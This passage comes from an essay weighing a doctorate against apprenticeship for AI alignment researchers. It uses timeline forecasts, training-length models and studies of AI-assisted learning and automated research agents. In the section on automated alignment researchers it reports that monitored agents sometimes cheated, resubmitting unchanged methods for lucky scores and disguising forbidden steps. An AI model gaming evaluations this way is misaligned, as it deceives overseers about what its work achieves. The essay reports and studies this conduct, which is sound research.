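| Training costs twice as much because AI does the apprentices' work | 20 | 2.5 | 0.125 | 8 |

Spending on education is 5 in every row because innovators spend a fixed share of their royalties on it. Easier learning therefore gives people broader knowledge without shortening their training. In Jones's simpler model, where newcomers only have to learn a fixed minimum, it would let them start sooner. Training might also be shorter if people could get so much knowledge from AI systems that their own breadth added little to their ideas.

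The last row is based on the assumption that apprentices do useful work in return for part of their training. For example, a student might clean data for a senior researcher in return for the researcher's time. If an AI system cleans the data instead, the student has to offer something else.

### Borrowing knowledge

Jones expects AI to make research teams smaller. In an April 2026 talk, available in the San Francisco Fed's *AI in Research & Development* (2026), he contrasted the two Wright brothers with the people from about 30 doctoral disciplines needed for modern jet engines. An AI system can supply some of the knowledge that specialists now get from teammates. Jones already asks AI some of the questions he used to give research assistants.

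He also presented results on what he calls the pivot penalty. The further researchers move from their earlier work, the less impact their new work tends to have, and this penalty has grown since the 1970s. If AI makes it easier to enter another field, the penalty should start to shrink.

*Orchestrating GenAI for Interdisciplinary Research* (Hayati, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied 15 interdisciplinary researchers, who relied on generative AI to fill gaps in their knowledge but kept control of the search for new ideas. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), a position paper, argues that agents make it easier to work in an unfamiliar field, though they help less where training data are sparse or conventions are highly specialized. *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* found no clear link between a subfield's use of AI and recent changes in its teams, so publication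 data don't yet show the change Jones expects.

Jones warned that language models make mistakes that people can't easily spot outside their own expertise, and that a single mistake can ruin a project. So a researcher who relies on AI for part of the knowledge they need still has to learn some of that part, which reduces the time saved. Mi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain*, raise the concern that AI may also filter out information that later proves valuable. In their theoretical model, AI speeds up innovation when knowledge is very scarce or very abundant but can slow it down in between.

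### Learning with an AI assistant

Whether AI speeds up learning seems to depend on how people use it. In the experiment closest to research training, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library, some with AI and some without. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that the AI users scored 17% lower on a later test without AI and did not finish significantly faster. Developers who delegated the work to the AI scored lowest.

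Contractor and Reyes (2026) found the opposite overall effect in a trial with 211 people. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average person ahead of about 61% of the comparison group. Most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had it generate text lost their gains when they had to work without it. But people chose how to use the assistant, so the ones who asked for explanations may have been more motivated.

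Several other experiments suggest that help with a task can hide a lack of learning:

- In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people solved fraction problems with or without an AI that would give them the answer on request. Those who had used it later did worse without it and gave up more easily.
- In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who had not asked. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask.
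- In a trial by Fan and colleagues (2025), ChatGPT improved the essays of its users but not their knowledge of the subject.

An assistant designed for teaching may help people learn more than an ordinary one. *AI Cosmos* (2026) describes a tutor whose users learned 0.56 standard deviations more than users of an ordinary assistant. They also learned more than users of a standard model acting as a teacher, but that difference was smaller and could be due to chance.

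These are mostly short experiments, and *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that such results don't by themselves establish a lasting loss of skill. The results still make a first paper as lead author a less reliable sign that training has ended. A newcomer with an AI assistant may learn less than her predecessors did and still publish sooner. That matters less if she will always have the assistant, but she still needs to know enough to notice its mistakes.

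### Faster discovery and a more distant frontier

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, analysed 2.1 million preprints and found that authors who adopted language models for drafting then produced 24% to 89% more papers, depending on their field and background. Complex writing used to be a sign of a better paper, but among papers written with these models it was associated with lower quality. Newcomers therefore have more to read, even if the field hasn't advanced, and one less way to decide what is worth reading.

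Earlier forms of AI were also associated with higher output. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences, most of them from before language models. Researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as other researchers and first led a project after 7.3 years instead of 8.7. Papers that used AI had 5.6 authors on average, compared with 6.9 for other papers. This may partly explain the earlier leadership, because a larger share of people in smaller teams get to lead, whatever they know. AI users may also have worked in better-funded groups, although Hao and colleagues still found higher output when they compared people with similar early careers.

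The same study found that papers using AI covered a range of topics about 5% narrower, because they clustered in areas with plenty of data. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) associates AI use with more novel papers. Both findings can be true, since individual papers can combine unusual ideas while the papers as a group concentrate in the same areas.

More papers don't necessarily mean faster progress. Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) models research as a set of tasks in which slow ones hold up the rest. At one moderate strength of these bottlenecks (θ = −1 in his notation), his formula reduces to

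speed-up = 1 / (γ/√C + 1 − γ)²

where γ is the share of tasks that AI does and C is how many times cheaper it does them than people would. If AI does half the tasks 100 times more cheaply, the same budget buys progress 3.3 times as fast as people alone would achieve. Even if AI did those tasks for nothing, the figure would rise only to 4. If it did nine-tenths of the tasks 100 times more cheaply, progress would be about 28 times as fast.

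Such a speed-up would add to the burden of knowledge. In the earlier example, where ε is 1 and δ is 2, breadth shrinks by 1% for every 1% of productivity growth. If growth rose from 1% to 4% a year, breadth would shrink by 4% a year instead of 1%, unless AI also made learning or borrowing easier at a similar pace.

### The work of apprentices

Hao and colleagues found that papers using AI had 31% fewer junior authors (people who had not yet led a project) and 11% fewer senior ones. This may be because computational projects need fewer people, but we would also expect it if AI replaced the tasks that scientists usually give to beginners.

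*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) models how automation could disrupt learning from experts. In the model, a novice who works alongside an expert acquires knowledge that the expert can't put into words, and has the expert's skill by the next period. Automating entry-level work raises output at first, but it can reduce the number of these apprenticeships and slow later growth. Research taste seems to be this kind of knowledge. Alignment mentors take on newcomers partly for help with their own projects, so they may have less reason to do so if agents provide that help more cheaply.

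### Automated alignment researchers

Anthropic has tested how much of this work agents can do. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built agents from Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic language model, and had them correct ten faults in small open models. These included deception, revealing private information, and sycophancy, which means agreeing with users who are wrong. Chen Yueh-Han, the lead author, did the work as an Anthropic fellow.

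Four agents first surveyed the literature on a fault. Five others then worked on it in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, wrote a short paper describing it and submitted its code to a monitoring model for approval. It then trained the faulty model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and a separate program scored the result. The agents shared their results and tried again. The score was the share of the remaining gap that a method closed:

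share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 on a test with a maximum score of 1 closes half the gap to that maximum. Chen and colleagues combined three to five tests for each fault so that a method received no credit if the model's score on any one of them did not improve.

Anthropic reports that the agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

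For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. They covered seven of the faults, and the agents beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, excluding graphics processors, and the researchers were paid $150.

The comparison method favours the agents, though. Anthropic's headline figures for deception are 85% for the agents and 20% for people. The agents' figure averages the best of about 150 attempts from each run, while the human figure averages single proposals from six people. The agents' lead over the best human proposal was only 20%. The human researchers also could not see their results and revise their proposals, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

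In another test, the agents did no better when they started from a researcher's idea than when they chose their own direction. Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. But the agents depended on what people had published. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same published technique, and in a single trial without the literature survey, the agents closed 21% of the gap, down from 29%.

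The agents also needed supervision. Monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a lucky score, and in some it disguised a forbidden step.

Chen and colleagues say their results may not extend to open-ended problems that people can't easily check. They did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training, and the methods may have damaged abilities the team did not measure. Researchers at leading companies, with more time and resources, might have proposed better methods. The laboratory measured all of these figures itself, and its own models did the monitoring. Anthropic had made a similar claim in April, when it said its agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model under a weaker model's supervision. Chen and colleagues have released their code and benchmarks, so others can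 check the newer result.

### Agents on open-ended questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions with no score to improve. They took the questions from unpublished conference papers and asked an author of each paper to review what the agents produced. One question, about how language models' personas are structured and how far people can control them, is close to alignment research. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables receives data unlike what it was built for.

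The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. Reviewers gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The reviewers found the first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small or hand-picked data, dropped them after weak tests and never started over. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

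Yet the agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired failing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the results were known, 9 of 11 colleagues predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they could not fix.

Two questions are a small sample, and the reviewers had already chosen their own approaches and knew that AI had written the papers. Some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and the team acknowledges this could have affected the study's design and interpretation. Most of the same failures appeared when the team repeated the table question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The result may not hold for long, and the team plans to test newer models.

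### Which research skills agents replace

The same model did well in one study and badly in the other, probably because the feedback differed. Chen and colleagues had already chosen the faults, selected the tests and checked that they worked. Their agents got a score about every half hour, so they could try about 150 methods and keep the best one, with little need to know in advance which idea was good. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the agents had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer.

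Agents therefore seem to be replacing the skills of searching the literature, writing and debugging code, running experiments and improving a method against a fixed measure. Kirgis and colleagues' study, which was done outside the companies that built the models, supports the first three. The claim that agents can beat experienced alignment researchers on a fixed measure still rests on Anthropic's own results.

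Neither study shows that agents can replace a researcher's ability to choose a question, design a test that measures the right thing, or recognise that a project has failed and start again. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) also find in *AI in Science* that the returns to AI differ between stages of research, with strong tools for design and subtler ones for generating questions.

AI agents are replacing many of the skills that short alignment programmes teach or select for, such as building and training models. Newcomers have usually developed their judgement while doing this work. If they delegate it, they can finish more projects and see how more ideas turn out, but they may understand each result less well. A programme such as MATS could test this by randomly assigning some fellows to do their own coding for one project, then comparing how well the two groups choose and design their next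 project.

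## What a doctorate is worth to an alignment researcher

A newcomer who finishes a short programme can take a research job or spend several more years on a doctorate. The doctorate should make her better at research, but she could spend those years working instead. Giving up those years of work matters more if AI systems will soon do the research themselves or make it irrelevant. The value of a doctorate therefore depends on her research horizon, the number of years after she starts research training in which her work can still matter.

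### The best length of training

Jones's rule for when a researcher should stop studying, which came up earlier in connection with life expectancy, also works for a short horizon. She chooses her years of training, E, to make

f(E) × (productive years left after training)

as large as possible, where f(E) is how much she can produce in a year after E years of training. At the best length, the gain from one more year just equals the output she gives up. Jones notes that the rule also holds for someone who wants fame or income, if these rise with her output.

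Jones gives no formula for f(E), so the numbers that follow are only illustrative. Suppose that her ability doesn't change with age and that f(E) = E^0.2. Doubling the length of training then raises yearly output by about 15%. If her horizon is H years, she maximizes

E^0.2 × (H − E)

This is largest when 0.2 × (H − E) = E, which gives E = H/6. For a horizon of 40 years, the best length of training is 6.7 years, about as long as a typical American doctorate, and for a horizon of 10 years it is 1.7 years.

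The shape of the curve also matters. In Jones's simpler model, newcomers need a fixed minimum of study, so the curve is a single step. If alignment research had a step at five years, someone with one year of training would be useless at any horizon. People in short programmes do publish useful papers, so a curve that rises quickly and then flattens seems more accurate. But researchers who have to choose the questions may still face something like a step.

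### Five years of training against one

Let one unit of research be what someone produces in a year after a one-year apprenticeship. On the same curve, someone with a five-year doctorate produces 5^0.2, or 1.38 units a year. Over a horizon of H years, the totals are

apprenticeship: H − 1

doctorate: 1.38 × (H − 5)

Over 10 years, the apprentice produces 9 units and the doctorate holder 6.9. Over 20 years, the apprentice produces 19 and the doctorate holder 20.7. The doctorate holder produces more only if the horizon is longer than about 15.5 years.

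This comparison is unfair to the doctorate because it leaves out the research that doctoral students do. If a student produces half a unit in each doctoral year, she has 2.5 units by the time she graduates, and the threshold falls to about 9 years. (It is about 10 if the apprentice also produces half a unit during the apprenticeship year.) But some of what she learns may soon be out of date. If that halves her advantage, so that she produces 1.19 units a year, the threshold is about 26 years ignoring her doctoral research, or 13 counting it.

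The table gives these and other thresholds. The median American doctorate in computer science takes seven years, while doctorates in some countries take three.

| Doctorate | Yearly output afterwards | Horizon needed if students produce nothing | Horizon needed if they produce half a unit a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five years | 1.38 | 15.5 | 9.0 |
| Five years, half the skill advantage | 1.19 | 26.1 | 12.9 |
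| Three years | 1.25 | 11.1 | 5.0 |
| Seven years | 1.48 | 19.6 | 12.3 |
| Five years, output tripled | 3.00 | 7.0 | 5.8 |

The last row comes from an online discussion of *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, where one commenter thought it plausible that a doctorate could triple the quality of someone's research. A few research projects matter far more than the rest, so a modest improvement in judgement could greatly improve results. If so, the figure of 1.38 is much too low.

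The table's most important assumption, which it never varies, is that the apprentice learns nothing after her first year. Suppose instead that her yearly output rises steadily from 1 unit to 1.38 over ten years of work. By the end of year five she has produced 4.3 units, while the doctoral student has produced 2.5. The doctorate holder is more productive for the next six years, but she gains only about 0.7 units before the apprentice's yearly output catches up, so her total output never does. With these numbers, a doctorate can lead to more total output only if the apprentice needs more than about 16 years of work to match the doctorate holder's yearly output.

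A long time horizon doesn't justify a doctorate by itself, so the case for one depends on whether it also teaches something that people rarely learn in a job.

### How long the horizon might be

Forecasts of when AI will match people at most intellectual work differ by decades. In July 2026, the median forecast on the website Metaculus was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system." *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports much later median dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records. These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100 and use a demanding definition, under which AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In another 2026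 report, the institute said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

Someone who applies for a doctorate in December 2026 would normally start around September 2027 and finish a five-year programme in 2032. If her work stopped being useful once AGI arrived, the later of the two Metaculus dates would give her a horizon of about five years, ending around when she graduated. The institute's dates would give her 20 to 23 years, long enough for the doctorate to be the better choice in every row of the table except the one where her skill advantage halves and she does no useful research as a student.

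A researcher's horizon might extend past AGI, since people may still have alignment work to do then. It could also end before AGI for some kinds of work. The experiments with Anthropic's agents suggest that AI systems may take over improving methods against a fixed measure well before they can choose good questions. Someone whose doctorate mainly taught her to improve methods this way might have a shorter horizon than a classmate with better judgement.

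Alex Lawsen, then an adviser at 80,000 Hours, made a similar calculation in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (2023). He used a Metaculus forecast that gave a 9% chance that AGI had already arrived and a 41% chance that it would take more than six years. If work after AGI is worthless, someone who delays her career by six years keeps 41/91, or 45%, of its value, so the delay is worth it if it slightly more than doubles her impact. Lawsen thought it very unlikely that work after AGI would be worthless, and he warned against taking such forecasts literally.

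His calculation gives a horizon of seven years as much weight as one of thirty. Counting years of work instead gives more weight to long horizons, because they contain more years of work. Suppose the horizon has a 60% chance of being 5 years and a 40% chance of being 25, and doctoral students produce half a unit of work a year.

| Horizon | Chance | Apprenticeship | Five-year doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|
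| 5 years | 60% | 4 | 2.5 |
| 25 years | 40% | 24 | 30.1 |
| Average | | 12.0 | 13.5 |

The doctorate does better than the apprenticeship on average, although the time left before powerful AI is more likely than not too short for it. A student who planned only for the median forecast of five years would therefore wrongly choose the apprenticeship. But research may be worth more when powerful AI is close, because fewer people will have had time to work on the problem. If a unit of research is worth more than about 2.7 times as much in the short case as in the long one, the apprenticeship does better.

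Lawsen concludes that personal fit matters much more than forecasts. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* agrees, although it considers it plausible that AI will transform society by the end of the 2030s. It argues that people's fit for particular roles varies so much that choosing the right one matters more than a few years' delay. One commenter on Lawsen's post objected that if forecasts have become shorter, fewer people should do doctorates, even if some still should. The two positions are compatible. An excellent supervisor could raise a student's output by far more than 38%, which makes a doctorate worthwhile even with a fairly short horizon. But the horizon could well decide the choice between an average doctoral programme and an average research job.

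### Whether a doctorate teaches better judgement

*More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, by Gleave, Ortega and McGowan, makes the fullest case for an alignment doctorate. It mainly presents the views of Adam Gleave, who has a doctorate from Berkeley and runs FAR.AI, an alignment research non-profit. He recommends a doctorate to people who want to become research leads, who generate and choose research ideas and decide how to respond to the results. He doesn't recommend it to most people who want to work on AI safety. An engineer on a strong team will learn to build and run experiments faster than a doctoral student.

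Gleave thinks it takes about five years to become a research lead. He considers the training unattractive if transformative AI is likely within five years, but much better if it is ten years away, since that leaves five years to contribute. In his account, training is slow because testing an idea can take six months, and a mentor helps because an experienced researcher can often tell at once whether an idea is promising. A student who proposes an idea every week and hears why it would fail gets feedback far more often than someone who has to finish each project to find out. She can also learn to predict the opinions of several good researchers and notice when her own judgement starts to differ from theirs.

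He thinks most people need at least an hour with a mentor every other week. Over five years that comes to about 130 hours, compared with about 12 for an hour a week in a 12-week programme. But a doctoral student gets those hours only if the supervisor provides them. *Why you shouldn't do a PhD*, an essay by someone who left a German doctoral programme in AI safety, describes students who work alone on projects that last months or years, with perhaps one meeting a week. Supervisors may also oversee many students and know little about some of their topics. The essay argues that companies and non-profits usually give more frequent feedback, although it agrees that a great mentor matters more than the type of institution.

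Several people in the discussion of Gleave's post doubted that doctorates teach judgement at all. One, who had a doctorate in cognitive psychology and neuroscience, estimated that students spend less than 1% of their time developing and evaluating research programmes. Another said many laboratories teach bad methods and reward obscure writing, and thought five years as a research engineer would probably be slightly better training than most doctorates. Someone replied in defence of the routine parts of academic training, such as comparing a method with a simple alternative, repeating an experiment with different random starting points and reporting the uncertainty. They said AI safety papers by people without doctorates or close supervision often lack these.

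Gleave also points out that doctoral students learn to predict whether a project will work but usually get little practice at judging whether the result would make AI safer. A student in a department where nobody works on alignment has to learn this elsewhere, for example by visiting an AI safety organization or interning at one.

Research leads tend to have doctorates. 80,000 Hours says the vast majority do, and Shah's *FAQ* (2021), which offers advice for alignment researchers, describes a doctorate as the typical way to become a lead but names several people who did so without one. This could be a selection effect, since universities admit people who already show promise at research. 80,000 Hours suggests that an applicant probably needs something like a first-author workshop paper and a third-author paper at a major conference to get into one of the top 20 machine learning programmes.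 Many current leads also trained before the short programmes existed, so they had fewer other ways to become leads.

A fairer comparison would follow people who were offered both a doctoral place and a research job, and count how many who took each option were leading their own research ten years later. If those who took jobs did as well, the doctorate's apparent advantage would come from selection. The two groups would still differ somewhat, because people choose the option that suits them, but the comparison would come much closer to settling how fast an apprentice catches up.

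### Research and freedom during the doctorate

How much a student produces depends mainly on whether she can work on alignment. Lawsen compares a doctorate to an entry-level research job, although the first year or two of an American programme may consist largely of classes. His examples of useful student work are the alignment researcher Alex Turner's thesis and a paper that Collin Burns wrote in the second year of his doctorate, both of which were unusually successful. *How to do a PhD in AI safety*, which a doctoral student wrote for others, suggests aiming for two or three major contributions over the degree.

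A student who works on an unrelated topic produces little of value to alignment before she graduates. In the five-year example, that raises the horizon she needs from 9 years to 15.5, and she may also have to learn the alignment literature afterwards. So the topic of a doctorate can matter more than its quality as general training.

Gleave considers research freedom one of a doctorate's main attractions. Students often have funding for three to five years, which he thinks is enough to try two or more ambitious lines of research. Managers usually choose the direction in industry laboratories, and many alignment non-profits already have an agenda when they hire. But some universities hire doctoral students for a particular project, and a student is unlikely to pursue an idea that her supervisor dislikes.

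Academic incentives restrict students too. The usual measures of success are papers and citations, so people crowd into fashionable areas and may choose a publishable question over a useful one. *How to do a PhD in AI safety* advises students to write a research agenda that differs from their supervisor's and explains how the work would reduce risk. That is good advice, but a student who follows it may publish less. Jobs have their own incentives. A company may prefer research that improves its products, and a researcher on a short grant has to think about the next one.

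Academic laboratories also have less computing power, and their students usually can't examine the internal workings of the most advanced commercial models. The essay's author often dropped ideas for lack of computing power, and called the problem medium-sized in the discussion below the essay. Students can still do interpretability research, build tests, probe models for weaknesses, and afford modest further training of existing models. But a method that works on a small model may have no practical effect until a company tries it on a large one. Company researchers can often test and adopt their own methods, and they hear sooner which problems are urgent.

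Gleave acknowledges that doctoral students' mental health is notoriously poor, though he suspects that independent researchers and staff at some alignment non-profits are no better off. This matters partly because a student who burns out in her fourth year gets much less from the degree than the 1.38 in the example.

### What employers ask for

The value of a doctorate as a credential varies between employers, and even between jobs at the same company. Anthropic's careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, says that about half of its technical staff have doctorates and about half had no earlier machine learning experience. Some never went to college. For full-time jobs, Anthropic generally requires at least a bachelor's degree or an equivalent mix of education, training and experience.

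Anthropic asks for more in some job advertisements. In one for research on training models, it lists a master's or doctorate in computer science, machine learning or a related field among the qualifications. In another, for alignment research, it asks for substantial experience in software, machine learning or research engineering and some experience contributing to empirical AI research, according to a copy of the posting on another site. Experience writing research papers is listed as an advantage.

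These figures don't show whether a doctorate helps an applicant, because Anthropic doesn't publish the share of its applicants who have one. If a quarter of equally capable applicants have doctorates, hiring half of its staff from that quarter suggests a strong preference for them. If three-quarters do, the company hires people with doctorates less often than others.

Google DeepMind has traditionally been stricter. Participants in the discussion of Gleave's post recalled that it expected a doctorate from research scientists but not from research engineers, and one thought the requirement was loosening. Neel Nanda, a prominent exception, was leading DeepMind's interpretability team in 2025 at 26 with only an undergraduate degree. He told 80,000 Hours, half joking, that the most important thing had been not to waste five years on a doctorate. In *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability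 Researcher*, he says his career would probably have been far less successful if he had tried to get one, but he also thinks a doctorate is right for some people.

Nanda attributes most of his success to luck, including that he entered the field early and that the team's previous leader unexpectedly left that role. People entering interpretability today join hundreds of researchers, many with more experience, so a similar rise is less likely. His career proves that a doctorate isn't necessary, but it is weak evidence about the average effect of skipping one.

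His account of hiring is probably more useful to newcomers. A manager has little information about each applicant and looks for evidence that is hard to fake, such as good public research. References help most when they come from someone the manager knows and trusts. A MATS fellow can get both in a few months, which weakens the argument for a doctorate as a signal. A doctorate also gives a student papers and references, but it takes longer and more researchers see the student's work.

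Credentials matter more outside the companies. Universities normally require a doctorate for a professorship, so the field needs some people to take one to have its own academic laboratories. Bilal Chughtai, in *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* (2024), argues that government agencies rely more on degrees than small companies do because agencies find technical ability harder to judge. Studying in the United States is also one of the easiest ways for some foreigners to get long-term permission to work there.

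### Leaving early and combining the routes

80,000 Hours and Chughtai both argue that a student can leave a doctorate early if a better opportunity appears or if AI advances faster than she expected. In the earlier example, a student who stays for all five years of a five-year horizon produces 2.5 units. If she learns after two years that the horizon is short and leaves, she has produced one unit and can work for three years at 1.15 units a year, for a total of 4.4, slightly more than the apprentice's 4. This option raises the doctorate's average in the 60/40 case from 13.5 to 14.7.

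Those figures assume that she recognises the change in time and acts on it. *Why you shouldn't do a PhD* describes its author's plan, made before starting, to reassess the decision later, and says this made it easier to leave. The essay says many others who should leave don't, partly because leaving feels like failure. Chughtai warns that leaving may upset a supervisor and make professors less willing to take other students interested in AI safety.

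An apprentice can change her mind too, but she needs longer to act on it. If she decides in January to do a doctorate, she usually can't apply until December or start until the following September. Chughtai therefore advises people who have just finished a programme such as MATS or ARENA, and have no definite plans, to apply even if they are unsure. He estimates that applying takes a few days to a few weeks of work, and most universities charge around $80. Applicants can turn down an offer, and a funded doctorate is more secure than a series of short research grants.

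Short programmes and doctorates also work well together. An applicant who has published through a programme has a better chance of a good doctoral place and knows whether she likes research. Gleave similarly suggests that a future research lead might first spend a year or two as an engineer. She would learn to build experiments quickly and could work more independently when she started her doctorate. He warns that going back to a student's income may be hard. 80,000 Hours gives a median of $222,000 in 2020 for software engineers in the San Francisco area.

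In the example, a one-year apprenticeship followed by a full five-year doctorate raises the horizon she needs from 9 years to about 12. The combination takes no longer than a doctorate alone if the experience shortens the doctorate by a year, which is easier where students can skip classes or begin their own project immediately. Students can also attend a short programme during the doctorate, where the main drawback is a few months away from their thesis.

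### Experimental work and theory

The curve f(E) probably differs between kinds of alignment research. The table shows how much this could matter, again assuming that doctoral students produce half a unit a year.

| Curve | Gain from doubling training | Best length, 10-year horizon | Best length, 20-year horizon | Horizon at which a five-year doctorate beats one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E^0.1 | 7% | 0.9 years | 1.8 years | 13.6 years |
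| E^0.2 | 15% | 1.7 years | 3.3 years | 9.0 years |
| E^0.3 | 23% | 2.3 years | 4.6 years | 7.4 years |

Experimental work is probably closer to the first row, at least for people who carry out other researchers' ideas. DeepMind's rough test for research engineers, quoted by 80,000 Hours, is whether they can reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours, or two to three months of full-time work. An Anthropic hiring manager would have interviewed anyone who could, within a few weeks, add a complex feature to a major machine learning library or fix a very serious bug in one. Someone with a computer science degree might reach that standard without a doctorate, and would probably improve faster on an engineering team. AI agents are also taking over much of this work, so extra years spent on it may lose their value sooner.

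People who lead experiments may be closer to the third row, because they need the judgement that Gleave describes. Interpretability falls somewhere between the two, because its experiments give quick results. Gleave thinks that working without a mentor may be only a modest disadvantage there, but a much greater one in areas where results come slowly.

The case for a doctorate is stronger for theory. A proof can take months, and a failed attempt may not show whether the question or the attempt was bad. Mathematics also dates slowly, so a theorist's advantage is less likely to fall by half. Theorists need little computing power, so one of the main drawbacks of a university doesn't affect them. 80,000 Hours suggests that being able to get into a top-ten doctoral programme in mathematics or theoretical computer science is a good sign of fit for theoretical work, and adds that many theorists in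 the field have such doctorates.

However, that test measures ability before the doctorate, so it gives no reason to think the degree is necessary. In 2023 the Alignment Research Center, one of the few organizations then hiring theorists, was open to people with no research background. It looked for creativity, experience with proofs or algorithms, a broad knowledge of mathematics and computer science, and evidence that the person had thought hard about alignment. Among Nobel laureates with similar training, theorists did their great work about four years younger than experimenters, which doesn't suggest that theory always needs a longer apprenticeship.

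Theoretical results may also take longer to have an effect. If engineers need three years to turn a theorem into something they can use, only work done at least three years before the end of the horizon counts. The horizon needed in the third row then rises from 7.4 years to 10.4, so a theorist who expects powerful AI in the early 2030s may have as much reason to hurry as an experimenter, even if she would gain more from a doctorate.
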